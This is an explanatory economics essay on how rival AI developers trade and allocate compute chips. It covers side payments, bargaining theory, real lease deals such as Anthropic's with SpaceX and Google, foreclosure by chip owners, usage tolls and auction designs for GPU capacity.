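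Free offers work in some games. In the ordering game, a developer that ordered extra alone would earn 12 instead of 10, but it would have to pay the other developer 2 to keep holding back, so it could secure only 10. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable. If ordering extra alone earned 13 instead of 12, each developer could secure 11 and the agreement would collapse. Whether free offers work can thus depend on small payoff differences that nobody outside the companies could measure.

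Side payments work better with three or more developers than with two. If one of two developers promises to pay the other a penalty for deviating, the other can cancel the penalty by promising to refund it. With three, a developer can promise a large sum M to each of the others, so either of them would have to refund 2M to cancel the penalty while receiving only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium can itself be stable. Two developers could get the same benefit by having a third party hold a bond.

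This result doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome, because inefficient equilibria can also remain stable with three or more players. It assumes that players don't form coalitions. If all but one act together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and the two-player problem returns.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type than players who make them simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a more direct remedy, a joint contract that forbids any further contracts between the same parties. Without such a clause, a developer could sign an agreement and then make a separate promise that undermines it.

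### Making commitments in small steps

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, offer a different solution. The trick with the payment of 20 works because one large promise changes the game before the other player can respond. In their protocol, players can make only small promises at a time:

1. Each player promises payments for particular outcomes. Its promises for any one outcome can't exceed a fixed cap per round. It can promise money to another player or promise to destroy it.
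2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes no, the promises stop.
4. The players make their choices and pay what they have promised for the outcome that occurs.

Suppose developer 1 is stuck on TPUs and developer 2 on GPUs, each earning 3, and they cap the increase in promised payments at 0.1 per round. In each round, developer 1 adds 0.1 to what it will pay developer 2 if they swap. After 15 rounds, the promise reaches 1.5. They stop raising it and swap, and each earns 3.5 after the payment.

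If either developer departs from the plan, both stop and keep their current chips. A single promise of 0.1 can't remove this threat, because developer 1 prefers its current chips by 0.5 and developer 2 prefers its own by 2. A developer that tries to get a better deal therefore ends up with no more than 3.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in any game with a finite number of players and choices, under two conditions. First, the players must start from a *non-degenerate* equilibrium, which roughly means that each player strictly prefers the choices it uses to those it doesn't, and that small changes in payoffs leave a similar equilibrium in place. Second, each player must end up strictly better off than at the start. Then, for some cap, the protocol has an equilibrium that reaches the highest joint payoff, divided in any way that meets the second condition. In the chip swap, the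 total payment can be any amount strictly between 1 and 2.

The first condition rules out starting points that a tiny promise can make unstable. In one of the paper's examples, two players earn 5 each and could earn 6 each, but each is indifferent between its current choice and another, so player 1 can disrupt that outcome with one round of small promises. The only equilibrium left gives player 1 at least 9 and player 2 only about 2, so player 1 has no reason to cooperate.

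The shared pool meets the first condition if developers choose loads in whole units. When each developer's load is 4, one that moved to 3 or 5 would lose 1. If developers can adjust in steps of 0.1, the smallest move loses only 0.01, so the safe cap may be much smaller and the process much longer. In Geffner and colleagues' constructions, the number of rounds is proportional to the number of players, the largest payoff and the number of choices, and inversely proportional to the cap.

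They also show that players who can't pay each other, but can promise to destroy money, can still reach any outcome that all of them strictly prefer to the starting one. Two developers in the ordering game could reach the better outcome this way, since both would earn 10 instead of 7. They couldn't arrange the chip swap, because developer 2 loses from it unless it receives a payment.

The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that the developers will reach it. They might disagree about how to divide the gain, or settle on a worse equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a default split, such as equal shares. They also argue that bad results can't be much worse than the starting point, because any developer can end the process after the first small round.

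"Social welfare" in the theorem means the players' joint payoff. At A = 15, the same protocol would help the two developers restrict output.

### When developers don't know each other's values

The payment ranges above assume that each developer knows what the chips are worth to the other. In practice, developer 2 knows much more about its own revenue and software than developer 1 does. Developer 2 also has a reason to exaggerate its loss, and developer 1 has a reason to understate its gain.

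Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study one buyer and one seller whose values for an object are private and statistically independent. They prove that, in general, no voluntary trading procedure can guarantee that the object goes to whoever values it more unless an outsider provides a subsidy. The reason, according to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, is that each side will reveal its true value only if it expects to profit from what it knows, and the gains from trade don't cover both profits.

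Suppose a cluster's value to each developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. The seller and buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, the seller asks for more than the cluster is worth to it unless that value is very high, and the buyer usually bids less than the cluster is worth to it. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 10. About 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable, so the developers lose only about 16 percent of the possible gain.

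The theorem applies when either developer might value the chips more. If developer 1 is known to gain at least 80 from the chips and developer 2 is known to lose no more than 70 by giving them up, both will accept a fixed price of 75 without revealing their exact values. Private information is therefore less of a problem when one developer is known to be much more productive. It matters most when the two are nearly equal, but then giving the chips to the wrong developer loses little value.

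A contract can also reduce the problem by linking the price to what the chips later earn, although developers may not want to reveal those earnings to a rival. The chip swap differs slightly because it involves two assets. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study when two parties with private information can trade two assets efficiently, with no outside money and both free to refuse.

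### When receiving a payment makes a company poorer

A payment can also change how companies compete. Altman, Caron and Kesidis (2018) model internet access companies and content companies in *Application Neutrality and a Paradox of Side Payments*. Every customer needs one of each, and demand falls as the two prices rise. A regulator then makes content companies pay access companies a fixed fee for each unit customers use.

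With two companies of each type, those that receive the fee earn less than those that pay it. In the equilibrium closest to the one without fees, a larger fee reduces the recipients' revenue. Solving the model's equations for a fee of 4 percent of the maximum price gives a drop of about 21 percent in the recipients' revenue and a rise of about 21 percent in the payers'. Because each customer brings the recipients extra money, they compete harder and cut their prices by more than the fee, while the payers can raise theirs. If the fee exceeds about 4.64 percent of the maximum price, no equilibrium exists in which both types charge a positive price.

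This result suggests that a fee that depends on use, such as a payment to a developer for every token its rival sells, could change both companies' prices and leave the recipient worse off. A fixed sum for handing over chips wouldn't have that effect. In the model, the companies also can't refuse the fee, whereas a real developer could reject a contract if it foresaw a loss.

### The argument that bargaining must fail

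Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that private bargaining can't correct a similar problem. In their model, firms replace workers with AI, and the displaced workers spend less on every firm's products. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only 1/N of the lost demand, where N is the number of firms, so all firms automate too much, and both owners and workers lose.

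An agreement among M of the N firms corrects only part of this. The members consider the harm they do to each other but ignore the harm they do to other firms, so their excess automation is proportional to 1 − M/N. With nine firms, an agreement among three reduces the members' excess by a quarter, and only an agreement among all nine would eliminate it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why such an agreement won't form:

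- Each firm gains by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do.
- Every firm harms every other firm, so many parties would have to negotiate.
- Rivals can't observe or verify how much a firm has automated.
- Automation is costly to reverse, so later punishment can't undo a violation.

The first reason applies to chips only in part. A developer on the shared pool would break a promise to run 3 units, and one in the ordering game would order extra whatever its rival did. But this undermines only unenforceable promises. If each developer in the ordering game signs a binding promise to pay the other 2 whenever the other orders only what it needs, neither gains by ordering extra. The chip swap doesn't have this problem, because neither developer wants to reverse it. After a sale of chips, the seller no longer has them to use.

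The number of parties matters a great deal when developers share a pool of chips. If only some of them agree to run less, the others respond by running more, as the outsider did when two of three developers merged. This makes a partial agreement even weaker than in the layoff model. By contrast, moving chips from one developer to another requires only a buyer and a seller, although a lease may also require the chip owner's consent.

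Verification is usually easier for chips than for automation. A cloud provider already measures how many chip-hours each customer uses and could report the totals to both sides. It would be much harder to check whether a developer had ordered more than it needed, or how it was using chips in its own data centre.

Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A developer can change its load on a pool within hours, so the others can respond quickly to cheating. A lease of four or five years is closer to the layoff model, because a developer that breaks an agreement by signing one may hold the chips for years.

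The case against bargaining is therefore strong when many developers would have to limit their use of an unmetered pool, but weak when one developer wants to buy chips from another. Such a sale can still fail if the two can't agree on what the chips are worth, and even a completed sale can leave users with less service.

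## Do rival developers already pay each other for capacity?

Rival developers already pay each other for capacity on a very large scale. Anthropic rents chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all have their own AI products, and Google also rents from SpaceX. Most of these contracts are closer to ordinary purchases than to side payments, because the supplier acquired the chips at least partly to rent them out. A deal works as a side payment when the supplier would otherwise have used the chips for its own models, but rents them out because a rival will pay more than the chips would earn in-house.

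The terms of Anthropic's contracts below come from its October 2026 prospectus, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The terms of Google's rental come from Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* and NewsGhana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*.

| Supplier and customer | Chips | Payment | Term | Can the customer leave early? |
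|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google to Anthropic | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon to Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft to Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after such a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
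| SpaceX to Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| SpaceX to Google | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after December 2026 |

### SpaceX and Anthropic

In late March 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, visited Elon Musk to arrange to rent computing capacity, according to the Hindustan Times. Demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had exceeded what the company's chips could handle. In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. xAI had built the site for Grok before SpaceX absorbed xAI in February.

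By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings. That is about $5.30 per GPU-hour.

SpaceX seems to have given up little by renting out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to link the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but ran into communication delays and an ageing network. Colossus 1 also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a large training run the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. The site is better suited to answering users' requests, which don't have to wait for each other.

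Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, citing The Information, reports that about 11 percent of Colossus's theoretical computing power did useful work, compared with 40 percent at rival labs. If Anthropic reached 40 percent on the same chips, it would get about 3.6 times as much useful work from each, more than the factor of two in the six-chip example. The ratio is only a rough guide, because training and answering requests use chips differently and nobody has published Anthropic's figure for this site.

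SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. At the June rate, Anthropic's rent alone comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the segment's first-quarter revenue.

Users of Claude gained too. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on its paid plans and ended the tighter limits that some subscribers faced at peak times. The buyer was short of capacity and expanded service at once, whereas a sale of chips can also raise the developers' joint payoff by cutting output, as in the six-chip example with weak demand.

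Of the deals in the table, this one comes closest to a side payment that moves chips to a more productive user. The later expansion is harder to judge because Grok's users may now be losing something they weren't losing in May. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rent from Anthropic and Google now makes up more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk is sidelining internal projects such as Grok Imagine.

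### SpaceX and Google

Google's deal with SpaceX, which became public on June 5, looks more like an ordinary purchase. Google called it "bridge capacity" for business customers whose demand had grown faster than Google could build, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). SpaceX had until September 30 to deliver the GPUs. If it fell short, Google could cancel or take fewer chips for a lower fee. SpaceX was therefore promising, at least in part, future capacity rather than a cluster that Grok was already using.

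Google's price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than twice what Anthropic's June terms imply. Anthropic's share included the older chips at Colossus 1, which probably explains much of the difference. Google's price falls within the $10 to $12 that SpaceX now charges smaller customers for Blackwells.

### Google's TPUs and its own researchers

Google is also the largest chip supplier to a direct rival. In October 2025 it agreed to provide Anthropic with up to one million TPUs and well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, in a deal worth "tens of billions of dollars", according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). A later agreement covers five gigawatts over five years, and Meta has also signed a TPU deal, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026).

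Google designs TPUs both for its own models and for sale, so it isn't obvious whether a TPU that Anthropic uses is one that Google gave up. A May 2026 Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, described Google researchers who had to queue for chips and sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. The sales had an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best use that Google gave up.

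But a queue doesn't show how large that cost was. Researchers don't pay for chips, so they ask for more even when the extra work would be worth less than the rent Anthropic pays. Google says it uses a rigorous process to direct its chips to the most important priorities. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets what it needs to build leading models.

Researchers who left Google are better evidence. Andrew Dai founded a startup, Elorian, after concluding that he couldn't get enough chips at Google to build models that understand images better. Anna Goldie left even though Google offered her more computing power to stay. Her company, Ricursive Intelligence, has raised $335 million and obtained about as much capacity as Google had offered. Investors were willing to pay the market price of chips for projects that had struggled to get them inside Google.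 This suggests that Google undervalued some of its researchers' work, but it also shows that they could get chips elsewhere.

The queue had other causes besides sales to rivals. In 2024, before the large deals with Anthropic, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter to make room for a big training run, and some researchers abandoned their work. If Google had sold fewer TPUs, it might simply have used the extra chips for larger training runs.

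An internal price would make the comparison easier. Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, gave researchers credits to spend on chips at a price that moved with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. The system could rank projects against one another, but not against an outside customer, because researchers couldn't exchange the credits for money.

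According to Sen, Musk told SpaceX's engineers to prioritize revenue per GPU over AI benchmark scores. This measure compares Grok's revenue directly with the rent that Anthropic or Google would pay, but it gives little weight to research that earns nothing for years.

### What the prices reveal

Both sides of a voluntary deal expect to gain, but the chips may not go to the developer who could create the most value with them, since another developer might have offered more if it had known they were available. When a deal doesn't happen, there is no price to observe. Meta may have refused to supply Anthropic because it had a better use for its chips, or the two may have failed to agree on a trade that would have benefited both.

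A developer may also pay part of the rent to keep customers away from a rival, which earns the developer more than it adds in total value. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

Investments between the companies complicate the prices further. Google has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon had invested $8 billion by October 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, while Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Google also owns roughly 5 percent of SpaceX.

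A supplier with such a stake gets back part of what its customer gains. Suppose developer 2 in the six-chip example owns 10 percent of developer 1. With strong demand (A = 30), developer 2's three chips are worth 63 to it and 90 to developer 1. With the stake, developer 2 would accept as little as 60 for them, because developer 1 would then gain 30 and developer 2 would own 3 of that. Stakes can help chips move to a better user, but they also give a supplier less reason to compete hard with its customer for sales.

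### When a developer has reserved too much

A developer has to order chips long before it knows how many it will need. Ordering too few sends customers to rivals, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too many, according to Axios. In the Hindustan Times story, some startups had to resell capacity after an expected surge in demand never came. The Information reports that startups with too many servers were trying to deal with them quietly, perhaps because investors and customers would see an open sale as a sign of weak demand.

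Contract terms determine whether surplus capacity reaches someone who can use it. Suppose a developer owes $6 an hour for a GPU, its own best use is worth only $2, and another developer would pay $5.

| Contract | What happens to the GPU | Value it produces per hour | Loss to the first developer per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent due regardless of use, no subletting | The first developer keeps it | $2 | $4 |
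| Rent due regardless of use, subletting allowed | The second developer rents it for up to $5 | $5 | At least $1 |
| Cancellable | The owner takes it back and rents it out again | $5 | None after the notice period |

A take-or-pay contract, which charges rent regardless of use, causes a further problem if the tenant can't sublet. Another hour of use costs the tenant nothing, so it may run jobs that are worth almost nothing, as a developer might after paying a flat fee for a shared pool. The right to sublet corrects this because the tenant then gives up $5 in rent for each hour it uses the GPU itself.

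According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion in commitments, about 80 percent of which were either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic spends less with Google than the agreed minimum, it has to pay the difference. The minimum hardly affects what Anthropic does while it is short of chips, but if demand for Claude fell, it could leave Anthropic with a lot of unused capacity that it had already paid for.

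The SpaceX lease is the main exception, but in late November Sen, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic would not renew the part covering about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered those chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below a market price of $6.53. That start date is consistent with the January exit in Anthropic's prospectus.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in June that the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. The discount suggests that SpaceX could find other customers, but at a lower rent. At $5 an hour, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month, and SpaceX would lose that amount for every month they were unused.

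The return doesn't mean that Anthropic needs fewer chips overall. Musk said a week earlier that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts. It may be replacing older chips with newer ones, which is how a rental market should work if someone else can still use the old ones.

Small developers find it harder to take over surplus capacity because they often want a few GPUs for a short time. Some investors now help them get capacity. One startup backed by the startup investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract. Y Combinator then arranged a cluster that its startups could share. But if demand for AI fell everywhere at once, most developers would be trying to sublet, and resale would protect none of them very well.

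### When the owner is also a rival

An owner that competes with its tenant has a reason to withhold chips or provide poor service. Economists call this *foreclosure*. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models foreclosure in access to AI models, and the same reasoning applies to chips by analogy.

In the model, one provider sells access to its AI model to the makers of rival applications and also runs its own application. It sets the access fee and the quality of service each application gets, including speed, reliability and features. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to buy access. They then choose how much effort to put into their applications, and users choose among the applications by quality and price.

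The provider gives rivals worse service than its own application if

α·m·s₀·(1 − s₀ + s) > p·ρ·η/q.

The left side measures what the provider gains by attracting users from rivals. Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the provider's service, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the fees the provider loses when poor service drives rivals away. Here p is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a rival buys access, η measures how strongly that probability responds to service quality, and q is the quality that rivals receive.

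A provider therefore has more reason to foreclose rivals when its own product is very profitable, and less when access fees are high or rivals can easily leave. If rivals have built their products around one provider, that provider may also treat them well at first and worsen the service later, stopping before switching becomes worthwhile for them.

Besanson finds that, whenever the condition holds, the provider gives its own application better service, and rivals worse service, than would maximise total welfare. Users of the rival applications lose directly from the worse service, and also because the rivals, with fewer customers to win, put less effort into their products. There is a further loss from users who switch to the provider's application only because the provider has made the alternatives worse.

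The paper's numbers are much less convincing than its mechanism. It reports that the condition holds for Google, but the condition fails with the values it uses. These are α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals for Google, and p = 0.15, ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.5 for every company. The left side then can't exceed about 0.084, whatever Google's market share. The right side is 0.0375/q, and solving the model's equations gives a q of about 0.19, so the right side is about 0.20.

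The paper also puts the gap in quality between Google's own service and its rivals' at about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its formula defines the gap as the left side minus the right side, so the gap couldn't exceed 0.084 even if Google lost no fees. The paper's range for the yearly welfare loss across Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, $35 billion to $95 billion, relies on these gaps and on assumed losses of $8 to $25 per user. Besanson presents the range as an illustration, not an estimate, and it shouldn't be used as a measure of actual harm.

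A chip owner could foreclose a rival by delivering late, supplying older chips or giving its own jobs the better network. During a shortage, it could also refuse the rival outright without losing rent, because other tenants would be waiting. SpaceX still rented capacity to Anthropic and Google. Under Besanson's condition, one possible reason is that Grok's small market share left SpaceX little to gain from a weaker Claude. By the same reasoning, Google's sales to Anthropic are more surprising, though its stake in Anthropic and the size of the contract both give it reason to sell.

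In the best-documented case of an owner limiting a rival, Meta asked for more access to Google's Gemini models in March 2026, and Google refused and capped Meta's use, according to The Indian Express' *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI models*, which relays a Financial Times report. The cap delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. But Google also limited several other customers, and by June it had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for more chips. Google would have had no reason to do either if it only wanted to hold back Meta. Meta may have suffered most simply because it had asked for so much.

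Google also lost business because of the cap. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had been using Gemini for tasks such as removing harmful content, and that it moved more of this work to its own model, Muse Spark. The right side of Besanson's condition includes this kind of lost business.

Anthropic supplies Claude to companies whose coding tools compete with its own product, Claude Code. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave those companies. Developers complained that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved chips to newer projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A chip shortage could produce the same symptoms as foreclosure. To distinguish the two, the paper suggests sending identical requests through a provider's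 own product and its public interface over several months.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the incentives of Google, Amazon and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that suppliers could limit, reprice or end its access. Companies list such risks whether or not they have happened, so the warning isn't evidence of misconduct. The three contracts give Anthropic some protection, since a serious breach by a supplier would release Anthropic from its commitment to that supplier, which in each case is tens of billions of dollars or more.

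The SpaceX lease gives Anthropic less protection. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can reclaim the chips on 90 days' notice without breaching the contract. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", though he also promised a reasonable transition. If the chips are still worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, the two could agree on a higher rent instead. But a tenant that expects a demand for higher rent has less reason to build its service around the chips, and Anthropic already spreads its work across chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD.

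## Which rules set before jobs run could correct the allocation?

A chip owner can most easily raise the rent on a tenant that would lose money by moving. Suppose a developer rents a cluster for 5 a month, could rent an identical one elsewhere for the same price, and would lose 2 by moving its models and data. Before the developer moves in, the owner can't charge more than 5. Once the developer's service is running on the cluster, the owner can ask for an extra payment of almost 2. A *pre-dispatch mechanism* settles who may use which chips, and who pays what, before *dispatch*, when a scheduler assigns jobs to particular chips and starts them.

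Moving jobs also wastes chip time, because chips produce nothing while the provider loads a different model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In the simulation in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, loading takes 30 seconds for a small model and five minutes for a large one that needs eight chips. If loading and later unloading a copy of the large model was assumed to cost $12, the provider began moving chips to it only when a sudden surge in demand lasted at least 1.5 hours. At a cost of $480, the surge had to last six hours.

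Deciding early has a drawback too, because nobody knows exactly what demand will be.

### Tolls

A *toll* is a charge per unit of use, equal to the cost that an extra unit imposes on others. The best load on the shared pool is 3 units per developer. At that load the toll is 3 per unit, because an extra unit used by one developer costs the other 3. The operator announces the toll, meters each developer's use and bills them, and both developers then choose 3 units.

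The pool now produces 36 instead of 32, but the developers are worse off. Each earns 18 and pays 9, leaving 9, down from 16 before the toll. The operator collects the other 18. If it gives 9 back to each developer, each ends up with 18 and has a reason to support the toll.

The refund has to be a fixed sum. If the operator promised each developer half of whatever it collected, A would get back 1.5 of every 3 it paid. Each developer would then run 3.5 units, and the pool would produce 35. An operator that kept the money would maximize its revenue by setting a toll of 6, which brings in 24 but leaves the pool underused.

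To set the toll, the operator has to know how much value other developers lose when their jobs are delayed, which differs between a chatbot and an overnight job. With ten equal developers, the toll rises to 5.4 because each one delays nine others. Developers of different sizes should be charged different rates. If A ran 5 of the 6 units and B ran 1, A would owe 1 per unit and B would owe 5, because A bears most of the delay it causes. A provider might find it hard to justify charging its small customer five times the rate of its large one.

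Broader taxes are easier to collect but less precise. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) surveys proposals to tax data centres' electricity (one is 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour), the number of computations a company performs, or the tokens it sells. A flat tax of this kind reduces use at busy times, but also at quiet times, when extra jobs delay nobody.

*On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) studies a penalty on users who choose among servers of different speeds. Without it, users send too many jobs to the fast servers, as in the example with ten jobs and two pools. A server that can process μ jobs per unit of time and receives λ has an average response time of 1/(μ − λ). The penalty makes each user count the delay at a server as 1 + βμ/μ_min times its real length, where μ_min is the speed of the slowest server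 and β sets the size of the penalty.

In one example, two users send 8 jobs per unit of time to servers with speeds of 8.5 and 0.6. Solving the model's equations for different penalties gives the results below. Total cost is the average number of jobs waiting or running.

| β | Load on the fast server | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.656 | 10.41 |
| 0.02 | 7.631 | 10.38 (the lowest possible) |
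| 0.05 | 7.605 | 10.42 |
| 1 | 7.499 | 12.57 |

A small penalty lowers the cost slightly, but a large one pushes too many jobs onto the slow server and raises the cost by a fifth. Kishor and Niyogi prove that total cost falls if the penalty moves every server's load the same fraction of the way from the equilibrium to the best allocation, without overshooting. They don't show how to find a β that does this. Their proof that the penalty shifts load towards slower servers applies only when all users send the same number of jobs.

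An operator can also charge some users and pay others. *When Mobile Crowdsourcing Meets Queueing Systems* (Li, Duan and Shroff, 2026) studies customers who choose between a reliable service and a queue whose length they know only from the last person who went there. Selfish customers sometimes crowd into the queue, and sometimes stay away when a visit would give later customers useful information. Without intervention, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. A scheme that collects charges and then pays them out as rewards brings it below 2 and never runs a deficit. In a continuous-time version of the model, the limit is 5. The paper's examples are restaurants and theme parks, but teams that choose between clusters using outdated queue figures have a similar problem.

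Tolls don't solve the two-chip trap, because there both developers have to switch at once.

### Auctions

An auction can choose a whole allocation in one step. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which takes its name from three economists, works as follows:

1. Each developer reports what each possible assignment of chips is worth to it.
2. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value.
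3. Each developer pays the harm its bids do to the others, which is the most they could have had without those bids minus what they actually get.

In the two-chip example, developer 1 gets 5 from the GPUs or 3 from the TPUs, and developer 2 gets 3 from the GPUs or 2 from the TPUs. The auction gives developer 1 the GPUs and developer 2 the TPUs, for a total of 7.

| | Value of its chips | Most the other could have had | What the other gets | Payment | Net gain |
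|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Developer 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Neither developer gains by lying, because its own bid affects which chips it gets but not what it pays for a given assignment. If developer 2 claimed that the GPUs were worth 4.5 to it, it would win them and pay 2, the amount that developer 1 would lose by taking the TPUs. It would end up with 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 it gets by bidding truthfully.

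Developer 2 is nevertheless worse off than in the trap, where it had the GPUs and earned 3. In the compensated swap, developer 1 paid it 1.5, leaving it with 3.5. Developer 2 received that payment because the swap treats the GPUs as its to give up. The auction treats all the chips as unclaimed, so the payment goes to the seller. Developer 2 might accept an auction of unallocated chips, but would oppose one that included the GPUs it is already using.

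The auctioneer can't solve this by giving developer 1's payment to developer 2. That payment is the difference between developer 2's two bids, so developer 2 would exaggerate the difference. By bidding 3.9 for the GPUs and 2 for the TPUs, it would raise the payment from 1 to 1.9. If it misjudged and bid 4.1 for the GPUs, the auction would assign both developers the wrong chips.

The organiser could also adapt the VCG formula to what each developer already holds. Developer 1 would still pay 1, but developer 2 would have to receive 2, the amount that developer 1 gains from the swap, so the organiser would lose 1. This loss is an example of the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for trades between parties with private values.

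*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG payments to sell places in the queue for an AI model. Each user bids what it would pay to move a request from the back of a batch to the front. Chips run faster when consecutive requests begin with the same text, because they can reuse their work. The auction therefore keeps such requests together and ranks the groups by their average bid, instead of serving the highest bids first. Three grouped requests with bids of 6, 2 and 1 average 3, so all of them wait behind a single request with a bid of 4.

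This grouping always keeps at least half the value that the best unrestricted order would produce. In experiments it kept about 80 percent of that value, while the unrestricted order made average delays up to 12 times longer. The auction raised total value by 12 to 18.6 percent over an equally fast order that ignored bids, when the requests' values were independent of the text they shared.

A user with a limited budget has less reason to bid honestly, because bidding truthfully in every batch may use up its money before its most important requests arrive. Harris and colleagues propose software that scales all of a user's bids up or down as its budget allows. But if users scale their bids by different amounts, a less valuable request can receive a higher bid than a more valuable one.

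Developers also often need chips in packages, and a *combinatorial auction* lets them bid on a whole package. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) gives the example of a bidder that prefers Nvidia's B200 chips but would accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. Other developers need an unbroken stretch of time. In July 2025, the auction-design firm Auctionomics and the exchange company OneChronos announced that they would develop a financial market for GPU capacity, and Salmon describes combinatorial bidding as the method behind it.

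The number of possible packages grows very quickly with the number of chip blocks, and 20 blocks give more than a million. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) notes that choosing the winners is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. According to the paper, such auctions are most suitable when only a moderate number of packages make sense. A chip auction could meet that condition by offering a short menu of cluster sizes and start dates.

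Simpler methods for choosing winners can lose much of the possible value. Suppose a provider has 10 GPUs. Developer A wants 6 and would pay 18, while developers B and C each want 5 and would pay 14. A *greedy* auction takes the highest bid per GPU first, so A wins with 3 per GPU against 2.8 for B and C. Neither B nor C fits in the remaining 4 GPUs, so the total value is 18, while serving B and C would have produced 28.

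*XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation* (Hossain and Ahmed, 2026) compares greedy and VCG auctions for bandwidth at a supercomputing centre. Each experiment can submit several alternative bids and win at most one. The VCG auction encourages honest bids but must find the best combination of winners again to calculate each payment, while the greedy auction mostly just sorts a list. In simulations under heavy load, both cut average delays by more than 80 percent compared with first come, first served. Using bids at all may therefore matter more than finding the best combination of winners.

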